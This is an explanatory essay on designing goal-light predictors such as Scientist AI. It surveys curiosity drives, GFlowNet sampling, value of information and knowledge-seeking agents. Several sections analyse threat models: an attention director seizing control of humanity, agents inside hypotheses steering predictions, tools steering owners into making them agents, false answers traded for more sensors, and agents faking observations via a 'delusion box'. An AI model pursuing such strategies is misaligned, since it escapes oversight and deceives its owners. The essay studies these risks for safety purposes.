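How long to think is harder to decide by accuracy alone. As Gwern notes, a network that learns only to reduce its error will spend as long as possible on every problem, so developers penalize it for each extra step. The right penalty depends on the price of computing and on how useful the answer is. A hospital would probably pay for more computation than a video game company would. This lets human values into the search, but as a penalty that people set in advance, so the network doesn't need a goal for what should happen to the patient.

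### Curiosity and selection

Some researchers think a search for knowledge requires a drive. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part that steers the learning with rewards and other signals. He thinks an artificial system built this way would plausibly need an innate curiosity drive to become generally intelligent. One of his reasons is that curiosity helped AI agents win the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which rewards are too rare for an agent to find by chance.

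Curiosity alone may not be enough to lead a system to good hypotheses about the world. Byrnes imagines a system that ignores the physical universe and spends eternity finding deeper patterns in Rule 110, a very simple program that produces complicated output. He suggests the system may also need a drive to pay attention to things such as people, language and technology.

He expects these drives to matter mainly early in training. An AI that already understands the world and wants to invent a better solar cell would seek out new information because it has learned that information helps. Developers could then turn off the innate curiosity.

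This account applies most directly to systems that learn by acting and start with no knowledge. A predictor trained on human records needs an early curiosity drive less, because people have already chosen what to write down, and they wrote far more about technology than about Rule 110. The later stage makes it harder to separate belief formation from decision-making, because curiosity that serves as a means requires an end. That end is a solar cell for Byrnes's inventor, but for a predictor it could be a more accurate answer to the current question, which gives the search a direction without a preference about the world.

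Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he sees discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention. Ordinary generative models produce many variants but don't test them, so they lose any good new ideas they produce. The evaluation can come from people or from a clear criterion, such as a valid proof, a program that runs correctly or a win at chess.

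Sutton is probably right that discovery needs evaluation, but evaluation doesn't require an agent with goals in the world. Bayes' rule scores an explanation of past data by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the data. A system can propose explanations, score them this way and keep those with the highest scores. Sutton's examples of AI systems capable of true discovery include AlphaGo, which chooses moves to win games, but also AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

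### The attention director

A capable searcher might pursue accuracy in dangerous ways even if accuracy is its only goal. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that software able to plan its own search might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct a version of this worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2008. It concerns a system that imitates people by predicting what they would do:

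1. Imitating a person means predicting the person's actions.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first and then direct all available resources toward the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realize this and try to do it.

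Cohen and Hutter accept the first three premises for the sake of argument. They object that the fourth is most plausible for long-term goals, while making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. They object mainly to the fifth premise, arguing that the attention director would have no reason to believe its choices affect the outside world.

To choose well, the attention director needs a model of the effects of its choices. In a narrow model, a choice affects only the rest of the current computation and the accuracy of the resulting prediction. In a wide model, the choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which could affect other things. For example, an unusual pattern of computation might make the hardware malfunction and send out a signal.

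Computers are built to prevent such side effects, so the attention director will never have seen one. Both models therefore fit its experience equally well, but the narrow one is simpler. If the wide model took 20 more bits to describe, it would start with about a millionth of the narrow model's weight, and nothing the attention director observed would raise that fraction. The attention director would then never look for a side effect to exploit.

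Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model requires more information than a system needs to predict people, even though predicting people already requires knowing a great deal about Earth, including the computers on it. A description of Earth includes only the choices that the attention director actually makes. To compare options, the attention director must also work out what would happen if it chose differently. This requires a rule connecting each possible choice to the state of a particular machine, and a description of Earth doesn't contain that rule.

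This rebuttal is convincing for a predictor that computes in isolation and then gives its answer, although Cohen and Hutter do not estimate how complicated the additional rule is. A system that knows a lot about computers might need only a few bits to specify it. The rebuttal fails if the system can search the web or run outside programs while computing. Its choices would then visibly affect the world before it finished the prediction, and the narrow model would no longer fit.

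Many AI agents now work this way. In Scientist AI, the scaffold would instead handle such requests and pass the results to the predictor as information. This keeps the predictor isolated, but a learned component that selects the requests would still observe their effects. (Cohen also co-wrote the July 2026 paper on Scientist AI.)

### How the Explainer works

In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, a trained model called the Explainer finds hypotheses by proposing a small set of unobserved statements relevant to a question. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor then assigns a probability to each step and uses the results to answer the question. The system repeats this with different sets of statements and averages the answers, which approximates a sum over far more explanations than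 it could list.

The Explainer can't make a statement true by proposing it, because only the predictor assigns probabilities. A poor Explainer can still do harm by leaving out an important possibility, so its search method matters a lot.

One way to train a model to propose explanations is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis by Tristan Deleu, applies this method to diagrams of the kind the doctor needed. In a typical setup, the network begins with an empty diagram and adds one arrow at a time. Each finished diagram x gets a reward R(x), equal to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. At the optimum of training, the network produces each diagram with probability

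P(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′)

where the sum runs over all possible diagrams. This is exactly the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead look for the single diagram with the highest reward.

Suppose the tomatoes in a greenhouse are wilting and there are only three possible explanations. The owner wants to know whether the tomatoes are safe to eat.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Share of samples | Chance that the tomatoes are unsafe |
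|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% | 1% |
| Faulty irrigation | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 30% | 1% |
| Contaminated fertilizer | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 20% | 90% |

A maximizer picks the fungus explanation and reports a 1 percent chance that the tomatoes are unsafe. A sampler draws from all three explanations in proportion to their probability, and its answers average about 19 percent. The maximizer found the best explanation but gave a dangerously wrong answer, because it ignored the 50 percent chance that this explanation was false.

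Sampling also limits the effect of errors in the scores. If the system overestimated the product for faulty irrigation as 0.11, the maximizer would switch completely to that explanation. The sampler would raise the explanation's share from 30 to 44 percent, and its answer about the tomatoes would fall only to 15 percent.

A search that uses sampling still involves choices, however. *Thompson sampling for improved exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) describes a GFlowNet as a policy that takes a sequence of actions and learns from a reward, a description that also fits a reinforcement learning agent. The difference is that the GFlowNet's actions here only add arrows to a diagram, and its reward depends only on the prior and past data.

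The difference between sampling and maximizing is also one of degree. If developers trained the network on the tenth power of the reward, 99 percent of its samples would be the fungus, and it would behave almost like a maximizer. Adding a bonus for randomness to ordinary reinforcement learning moves it toward sampling, but doesn't generally produce the right proportions. As Deleu notes, this approach is biased and can produce a diagram too often just because its arrows can be added in many orders.

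A GFlowNet also has to explore, because it learns the reward of an explanation only by trying it. The 2023 paper's method uses the network's uncertainty to guide this exploration, and it learned from fewer samples in two test tasks. This resembles the curiosity that Byrnes considers necessary, but it explores only a space of possible explanations.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that such a search can replace every kind of creative thinking. They say that any agency needed for creative thought belongs in the scaffold. This concedes part of Gwern's case, since the whole system may need some goal-directed search even if the predictor doesn't.

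The choice of reward matters as well. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* proposes using GFlowNets to generate conjectures and rewarding each one for how interesting it is. Someone has to define "interesting", and the definition will reflect what that person wants from mathematics. A search for probable explanations avoids this problem but may produce many that are true and useless.

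### Hypotheses that contain agents

Some good explanations involve agents. The best explanation for missing money may be that the treasurer stole it, and a predictor can believe this without adopting the treasurer's goals. But in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the possibility that an agent inside a hypothesis could try to influence the predictor considering that hypothesis.

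The Solomonoff prior is an idealized prior that covers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) explains that some very short programs simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules, shows how little code a rich world can need. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use the prior to make decisions. They could then make their program output the same data that those people have observed. After the program had gained weight by predicting correctly, the beings could insert a false prediction when it would serve their interests.

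Cohen and Hutter reply that such a program would not be the simplest explanation of the data. To match our observations, the beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds they might want to influence. A program that picked our world directly from the same collection would make the same predictions without the beings, and Cohen and Hutter expect it to be much simpler. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own world too.

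Another objection, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone else using it. This objection may not be decisive, because David Matolcsi (2024) holds in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the malign prior argument doesn't really depend on the Solomonoff prior. Cole Wyeth reports in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he used to reject the argument because he thought a correct prior should simply track reality, but has partly changed his mind.

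If the argument has any force, it is another reason to average over explanations instead of choosing one. A hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a million can change an averaged probability by at most one in a million, however clever the agents in it are. If a system kept only the top explanation, those agents would have no influence until their hypothesis ranked first, and then they would control every answer.

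Averaging over hypotheses doesn't help if one that gives dangerous answers has most of the weight. Scientist AI would then depend on its guardrail to withhold those answers. Real neural networks can't simulate whole universes, so for them a hidden optimizer that arises in training seems a more realistic danger than beings simulated by a very short program.

### What AI discoveries in 2026 show

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. This fits Sutton's account, because a program can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Checking requires no goals beyond applying the rules of logic. But the systems that searched for the proofs were often agents trained to complete tasks, so their success doesn't show that a sampler like the Explainer could have found the same proofs.

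The evidence is less encouraging in fields where nobody can check an idea quickly. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for the scientific puzzles in recent biology, medicine, chemistry and social science papers, without showing them the papers' own hypotheses. They then asked the scientists who wrote the papers to rate five of the AI hypotheses for their paper on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

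Models trained to reason before answering proposed hypotheses about as diverse as those of the human authors, while other models tended to converge on similar ideas. But every model proposed far fewer null hypotheses than the human authors did. A null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, and in 90.6 percent of those papers, no model did.

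This may be partly because scientists publish positive results more often than negative ones. It also suggests a simple test for the Explainer, since a sampler that matched the posterior would propose "no effect" as often as the evidence warranted, even if journals rarely published that result.

The models were also poor judges. On each of the four ratings, no model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Two of the models rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.3 to 6.2 and 6.7 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale).

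These results support Sutton's view that evaluation is a greater obstacle than variation, but the judges included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since surpassed. The ratings also measure scientists' opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses even when they rated them equally highly.

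Bao and colleagues got better judgments by training a model with 14 billion parameters on the scientists' preferences. It outperformed the leading AI judges by up to 27 percent and agreed with the scientists more than human reviewers agreed with one another. Such a model would provide the evaluation that a search lacks, but its scores would no longer depend only on the evidence. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more likely to be true, so a search for highly rated hypotheses might favour what they already believed. In fields where hypotheses can't be checked quickly, improving the search this way may therefore also let people's preferences influence which explanations the system considers.

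## Can the choice of questions bring strong optimization back?

A predictor without goals does nothing until someone asks it a question, so whoever picks the questions decides how to use its knowledge. Even if the predictor gives only probabilities for statements and never recommends an action, a short series of questions can find the highest-scoring plan out of a million, as a maximizer would.

### Twenty questions to the best plan

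Suppose a shipping company has a numbered list of 1,048,576 possible plans for next year. A program asks the predictor whether the plan with the highest expected profit is in the first half of the list. The program keeps the first half if the answer is yes and the second half if it is no. It then asks the same question about the plans that remain. Each answer halves the list, and 2^20 is 1,048,576, so one plan is left after 20 questions. If the answers were correct, it is the plan with the highest expected profit.

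The predictor did the maximizing, even though its 20 answers were all probabilities for true-or-false statements and contained no advice. It had to work out where the best plan was to answer even the first question, while the program only kept track of the halves.

The company could instead ask the predictor for the expected profit of each plan in turn, and the program would compare the answers. Finding the best plan this way takes 1,048,576 questions. If the program stops after 20 randomly chosen plans, on average about 5 percent of all plans will score higher than the best one it found. Twenty questions can therefore produce a mild search or an extreme one, so a cap on the number of questions limits the search only if each question is about a single plan.

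A real predictor's occasional errors would be a weak safeguard. A wrong answer to the first question discards the best plan, but the remaining questions find the best plan in the other half, which is usually the second or third best overall. The last few questions compare only a handful of plans, so the predictor is less likely to get them wrong.

Banning the word "best" would not help much either. The program could instead ask whether a brilliant strategist, after a year of study, would choose a plan from the first half of the list. A filter could catch this only by judging how much planning an answer requires, however the question is worded. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument for Scientist AI does not cover this case, because it excludes agentic scaffolds.

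A company that wanted a mild search could ask about random plans until it found one with at least a 0.95 chance of making a profit. If one plan in 50 qualified, this would take about 50 questions on average.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

Asking for the best plan can also produce an unwelcome answer, namely that the AI should become an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a tool AI that looks for the best way to reach a goal with the resources its owners control, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be more useful than all the others. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

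This might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could have the owners copy the AI's software into an agent for some other stated reason, or get them to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the same point about Scientist AI. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, the steps it gave could include building an agent to do the work.

One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that creates an agent. The commenter also pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only routes between the places the user names, while Armstrong's tool considers every plan its owners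 could carry out. According to another reply, the argument works in a toy example, but it is much harder to say how far it applies to real systems.

The post's title claims more than its argument supports. Armstrong writes that the tool would be motivated to get people to turn it into an agent, but a tool can rank a plan first without wanting it to happen. An honest predictor would recommend a rival company's AI for the job if that AI were better and the owners could use it. The danger is that turning the tool into an agent may really be the best plan, and people who asked for the best plan have a reason to follow it. They could avoid this by asking only about plans that people would carry out themselves.

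### What an answer is worth

Questions can serve a goal even if they don't mention plans. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect its decision to turn out if it learns the answer to a question first. For an agent that maximizes expected utility,

Value of information = E[ max EU(action | answer) ] − max EU(action)

where EU is expected utility, each "max" picks the best available action, and E averages over the possible answers.

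The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative if the evidence is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. An agent can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway, so it switches to another action only if that action now looks better. Whatever the answer, its new choice is therefore at least as good by its new beliefs as its old one, and so at least as good on average.

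The theorem requires that the evidence be free and true, that it reveal which one of a fixed set of possibilities holds, and that the agent update by Bayes' rule (Pettigrew 2024, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*). Even then, evidence can mislead. In Pettigrew's example, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain. Someone who knows nothing more stays in. If she learns that it isn't raining, she goes out, and if it turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of 8. Checking for rain is still worthwhile, because it raises her expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

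Suppose an agent can choose option A, which succeeds with probability 0.96, or option B, whose probability of success is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.90. A free test would show which. Without the test, B has a 0.945 chance of success, so a maximizer chooses A. With the test, it chooses B if B's probability is 0.99 and A otherwise, so its average chance of success is 0.975. The test therefore raises a maximizer's chance of success by 0.015.

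An agent that accepts a 0.95 chance of success has no reason to run the test, because A is already good enough and no result would change that. If the agent required 0.97, it would have a reason to run the test, because neither option would qualify without it.

Good's theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent doesn't maximize. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem can also fail for agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. But under the theorem, an ordinary maximizer never has a reason to refuse free evidence, and it has a reason to seek any evidence that might change its choice. An agent that optimizes its actions very hard will therefore also tend to investigate very hard.

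### Does asking belong to believing or to acting?

An AI built on the proposal could optimize its choice of questions at full strength if asking them is part of forming beliefs, but it should do so only mildly if asking them is a kind of action. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people.

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means "related to inquiry"), imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn much more in that hour by watching the street or thinking through what she already knows. Standard theories of knowledge always permit her to believe what her evidence supports. But if she wants the count, she must do what counting requires, which includes ignoring most of that evidence. The norms of inquiry therefore forbid her to form beliefs that the norms of evidence allow. Friedman thinks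 both kinds of norm belong to the theory of knowledge, and she would resolve the conflict by denying that we may always believe what our evidence supports.

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, replies that the norms of inquiry are more plausibly practical. Pettigrew handles them with ordinary decision theory. In Pettigrew's version of the story, a glazier who is counting the windows overhears a stranger describe a numb face, blurred vision and difficulty walking. She should stop counting and work out what is wrong, because the stranger may be having a stroke. Whether to finish an inquiry or follow up new evidence first depends on what is at stake.

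Friedman calls inquiry a goal-directed activity, and so do critics who consider its norms practical. For the design of an AI, this agreement matters more than how the norms are classified. The glazier's evidence supports beliefs about the passersby and the windows equally well, and she studies the windows because she wants a contract.

An AI that chooses its own questions also needs an aim, and there are three obvious sources for one. It could ask whatever helps with a mild goal, but then it will stop asking early. It could value knowledge for its own sake, but that makes it a knowledge-seeking agent, whose only reward is what it learns. Or it could let people choose, but then their time and imagination will limit what it learns.

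### Asking for the sake of a mild goal

Stopping an investigation early is often good. An agent with a practical goal has no reason to keep investigating once no evidence it could feasibly gather would change its choice, and an agent that accepts good enough options usually reaches that point sooner than a maximizer.

But the agent may stop investigating before it learns about side effects. Suppose the gardening robot has only the goal of getting rid of aphids with a probability of at least 0.95. It will use the first pesticide that qualifies, without checking whether it kills bees. Its designers could add a requirement that the chance of harming bees on each use be below 1 percent. The robot would then have a reason to investigate harm to bees, but not harms its designers hadn't thought of.

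A strict requirement can also make an agent investigate almost as hard as a maximizer would. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pesticide harms bees less than 1 percent of the time, the robot would need about 300 trials without any harm. For a limit of 0.01 percent, it would need about 30,000.

An agent with a modest goal can still optimize hard when choosing how to investigate. Friedman notes that philosophers disagree about whether people should take the best means to their ends or only good enough ones, and she leans toward the best. An agent that wanted only a tidy garden would be optimizing hard if it always chose the best possible way to study the garden. The limits on its search would have to cover its choice of questions as well as its choice of pesticide.

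Separating the predictor from the robot helps here. If developers have already trained a predictor on broad data, what it has learned about bees doesn't depend on the robot's focus on aphids. The robot's program could then send the predictor a fixed list of questions about side effects before every action, whether or not the answers would help with the task.

### Asking for the sake of accuracy

An AI could instead choose questions by how much they improve the accuracy of its beliefs. As Pettigrew describes, Graham Oddie proved a counterpart to Good's theorem in 1997. If a strictly proper scoring rule measures accuracy, free evidence of the same kind never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs, and raises it whenever the evidence might change those beliefs.

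In the earlier example, the agent content with 0.95 had no use for the test of option B. But a belief of 0.5 about which version of B is real has an expected squared penalty of 0.25, and the test would reduce this to 0. A system that valued accuracy would therefore have a reason to run the test even if it had no decision to make. Pettigrew points out that practical reasons to investigate can run out, but that short of certainty, some further evidence could always be expected to improve a belief. So a system that valued accuracy would have a reason to keep investigating until it was certain, although the evidence may be unavailable or take too many resources to gather.

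Accuracy alone also doesn't determine which questions matter. Pettigrew contrasts learning how many blades of grass are on a neighbor's lawn with learning about the fundamental nature of reality. Suppose one study would reduce the expected squared error of a belief about the lawn from 0.25 to 0.05, and another would reduce that of a belief about whether a drug is toxic from 0.10 to 0.08. If both beliefs count equally, the AI should study the lawn. It should study the drug only if that belief counts more than ten times as much. Giving a whole question more weight leaves honest reports optimal, unlike giving more weight to errors on rainy days. But someone has to choose the weights, and that choice affects what the AI investigates.

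Adding up accuracy across many beliefs also creates a problem, because an agent may sacrifice the accuracy of one belief to improve the rest. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a woman named Emily who sees a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the others will come out with probability 0.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out.

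If Emily believes her eyes, her best option is to give each of the other ten children a probability of 0.5, for a total expected squared penalty of 2.5. If she denies what she sees, she gets a penalty of 1 for that false belief but can be certain, and correct, about the other ten, so her total penalty is only 1.

Selim Berker gave a more familiar example in the same year. An atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organization only by coming to believe in God, and the research would give him many new true beliefs. Berker objects that these true beliefs would not justify his belief in God, just as benefits to many people do not always justify sacrificing one. An AI that maximized its total future accuracy could have a similar incentive to give a false answer, for example if the answer would persuade its owners to buy more sensors.

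Bengio and colleagues' rule for tool use in Scientist AI allows the system to use a tool only if this reduces the predictor's error on the current question, so it can't accept a worse answer now in return for better ones later. Better prediction must be the only measure of success for a component that chooses tools, as it is for other learned choices in the design. New documents must go through contextualization before they reach the predictor.

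The rule is easy to apply to a calculator, because the posterior already determines the right answer and the calculation brings the predictor closer to it. A web search is harder to judge, because a new document can change what the right answer is. Suppose the posterior is 0.9 that a server will be running at noon. If a search finds a notice of planned maintenance, the right answer might fall to 0.1. A prediction of 0.1 would score worse against the original posterior, even though the search was useful.

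The designers could update the posterior after each use of a tool. But then, if a component could shut the server down, doing so could also count as a success, since the outcome would be easier to predict. Allowing only tools that read information would prevent this particular problem. Bengio and colleagues leave the full design of tool use to later work, so it isn't clear how they would measure success in such cases.

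The rule also doesn't specify where the current question comes from. It keeps a component from pursuing accuracy on questions nobody asked, but only because someone other than the component asks the questions.

### Letting people choose the questions

In Scientist AI, the questions are chosen by a person or by a program with explicit rules that people can audit, so people can see the aims of the investigation. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the best way to do science is to seek out information as an agent would, so Bengio's team will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can still run searches and consult databases.

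The objection is most convincing when each question depends on the previous answer. If a scientist needs ten minutes to read an answer and think of the next question, she can ask about 50 questions in a working day. A program that asks one every second can ask 28,800 in the same time. People could narrow this gap by choosing the topics, their relative importance and a budget, and letting a program write the questions. Mistakes in those instructions would then matter more, because nobody would review each question before the program asked it.

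People could also ask the predictor what to ask next. If the shipping company wants to know which of a million possible studies would be most valuable, it can again find out with 20 yes-or-no questions. This search involves even more optimization than the search for a plan. To apply the formula for the value of information to a single study, the predictor has to work out the company's best plan for each result the study might have.

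A milder request would be for a few studies that each have at least a one in ten chance of revealing a serious problem with the company's current plan. The predictor could judge each study without looking for a better plan, and people would choose among those that qualified. They might miss the most valuable study on the list, just as an agent that makes decisions mildly might miss the best action.

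## What does an agent that values only knowledge do?

An AI that chooses its own questions could aim for knowledge itself. Such an agent would have no stake in profits or paperclips, but it has to act in order to learn, and its actions depend on how its designers measure knowledge. So it may not be a good way to get strong beliefs without strong goals.

### Three goals that sound alike

Designers could reward the agent for accurate predictions, surprising observations or information gain. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to it beforehand. An observation with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/256 carries 8 bits. Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

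Suppose a robot can sit in a dark, quiet closet, flip a coin it knows is fair, or watch a screen that shows one of 256 patterns at random each second. It can also flip a mystery coin that lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the robot considers these two probabilities equally likely.

| Activity | Expected surprise per observation | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting in the closet | 0 bits | 0 bits |
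| Flipping the fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Watching the screen | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Flipping the mystery coin once | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

If the designers reward accurate predictions, the robot goes into the closet, where its predictions are always right. If they reward surprise, it watches the screen forever. Only a reward for information gain leads it to flip the mystery coin.

Valuing accuracy can also give an agent a reason to investigate, as in the earlier test for option B. The question in that case was fixed, so the agent could improve its accuracy only by learning the answer. But the robot in the closet predicts its own future observations, so it can improve its accuracy by choosing observations that are easy to predict.

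The closet is a version of the "dark room" objection to active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both belief and action as ways of reducing surprise. Levine describes two standard answers. One is to specify which observations the agent should expect to receive. For example, an animal that expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and will avoid a cold room. The other is to reward the agent for expected information gain. The first answer adds a practical goal, so an agent that values only knowledge has to rely on the second.

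### Where the 0.53 bits come from

The first flip of the mystery coin has an even chance of landing heads, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The robot therefore expects 1 bit of surprise, the same as for the fair coin. Its uncertainty about which way the coin leans is also 1 bit. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises to 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

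The robot has gained 0.53 bits, and it would gain the same amount from tails. The other 0.47 bits of surprise are noise, which would remain even if the robot knew which way the coin leaned. In general,

Expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise

For the fair coin, the whole bit is noise.

The second flip of the mystery coin yields 0.21 bits of information on average, and the third yields 0.12. The expected total can never exceed 1 bit, because the robot started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. A single flip can also increase its uncertainty. If tails follows heads, the robot returns to even odds and loses the 0.53 bits it had gained. Total surprise has no limit, because every flip adds 0.47 bits on average, even when the robot fully understands the coin.

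### The formal agents

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents builds on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights them by the Solomonoff prior, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs someone to supply the rewards, and it may stop exploring too early because it expects less reward from exploring further. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs no external rewards and aims only to explore its world.

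Researchers have since studied two main versions, one that seeks surprise (called "entropy-seeking", since entropy is expected surprise) and one that seeks information. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both by the value they assign to a policy π. In simplified notation, the values are

Entropy-seeking value(π) = −Σₑ ξ(e) × log₂ ξ(e)

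Information-seeking value(π) = Σᵥ w(ν) × Σₑ ν(e) × log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- e is a possible sequence of observations from now until a fixed final step, and Σₑ adds up all such sequences.
- ν is a hypothesis about the environment, and Σᵥ adds up all hypotheses.
- w(ν) is the posterior probability of ν, given everything the agent has seen and done.
- ν(e) is the probability that ν gives to e if the agent follows π.
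- ξ(e) is the agent's overall probability for e, which is the average of ν(e) over all hypotheses, weighted by w(ν).

The information-seeking value is high when plausible hypotheses make different predictions about what the policy will lead to. For one flip of the mystery coin, the hypothesis that favours heads contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53. The other hypothesis contributes the same, so the weighted average is 0.53 bits. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, derives the general result that this formula equals the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses. A deterministic environment has no noise, so the two values are equal.

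The fixed final step keeps both values finite. Without it, they may be infinite, but the information-seeking value stays finite if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*).

Both agents are maximizers, since each follows the policy with the highest value. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to balance exploring against using what it knows, because exploring is its goal. He described this as unifying the rationality of beliefs with the rationality of actions. An agent built to optimize its beliefs strongly but its actions mildly would need to keep the two separate. A knowledge-seeking agent optimizes its actions as hard as its beliefs, because it improves its beliefs by choosing the most informative actions it can find.

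### What the agents learn

Knowledge-seeking produces good world models. According to Leike and Hutter, a Bayesian agent with the Solomonoff prior learns to predict the results of its own policy, but generally not the results of actions it doesn't take.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, showed that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Their result covers all computable environments, including random ones. They also showed that the agent doesn't mistake noise for information. A mild decision rule could make good use of these predictions, because it has to compare many actions but will take only one.

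The entropy-seeking agent has weaker guarantees than the information-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter report that both agents achieve value approaching the best possible in deterministic computable environments. In random environments, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

The agent can also go wrong because the Solomonoff prior leaves some probability that the observations stop. In an example from Leike and Hutter, two environments are equally likely. Action A reveals which one is real, but there is a 90 percent chance that the environment ends first. Action B reveals nothing and has a 50 percent chance of ending the environment. The entropy formula gives A a value of 0.43 and B a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses B even though it learns nothing from it.

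Leike and Hutter correct this by rescaling the probabilities of the observations so they add up to 1. A is then worth 1 bit and B is worth nothing. But the corrected agent prefers an action with a 90 percent chance of ending its environment, because the rescaled probabilities leave that possibility out.

Even the information-seeking agent can't settle every question. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment can rule this out before then, and there are always similar hypotheses with later dates.

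Some mistakes also end all learning. Orseau and colleagues showed that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where there is little to learn. But the agent has to foresee a trap to avoid it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, they proved that, under an assumption about the environment, such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Aslanides explains that to have this guarantee, an agent must explore so boldly that it eventually falls into any traps there are.

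No computer can run the exact versions of these agents. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can come as close as desired to the best policy if it runs long enough, but nobody can tell in general when it has run long enough.

### Would a knowledge-seeker deceive itself?

An agent that can change its surroundings may also be able to change what it observes. For example, a robot that has to keep a room clean could put a picture of a clean room in front of its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which agents would do this. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world, and that the agent can program to replace any observation with another.

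| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that is part of its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations narrow down the possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

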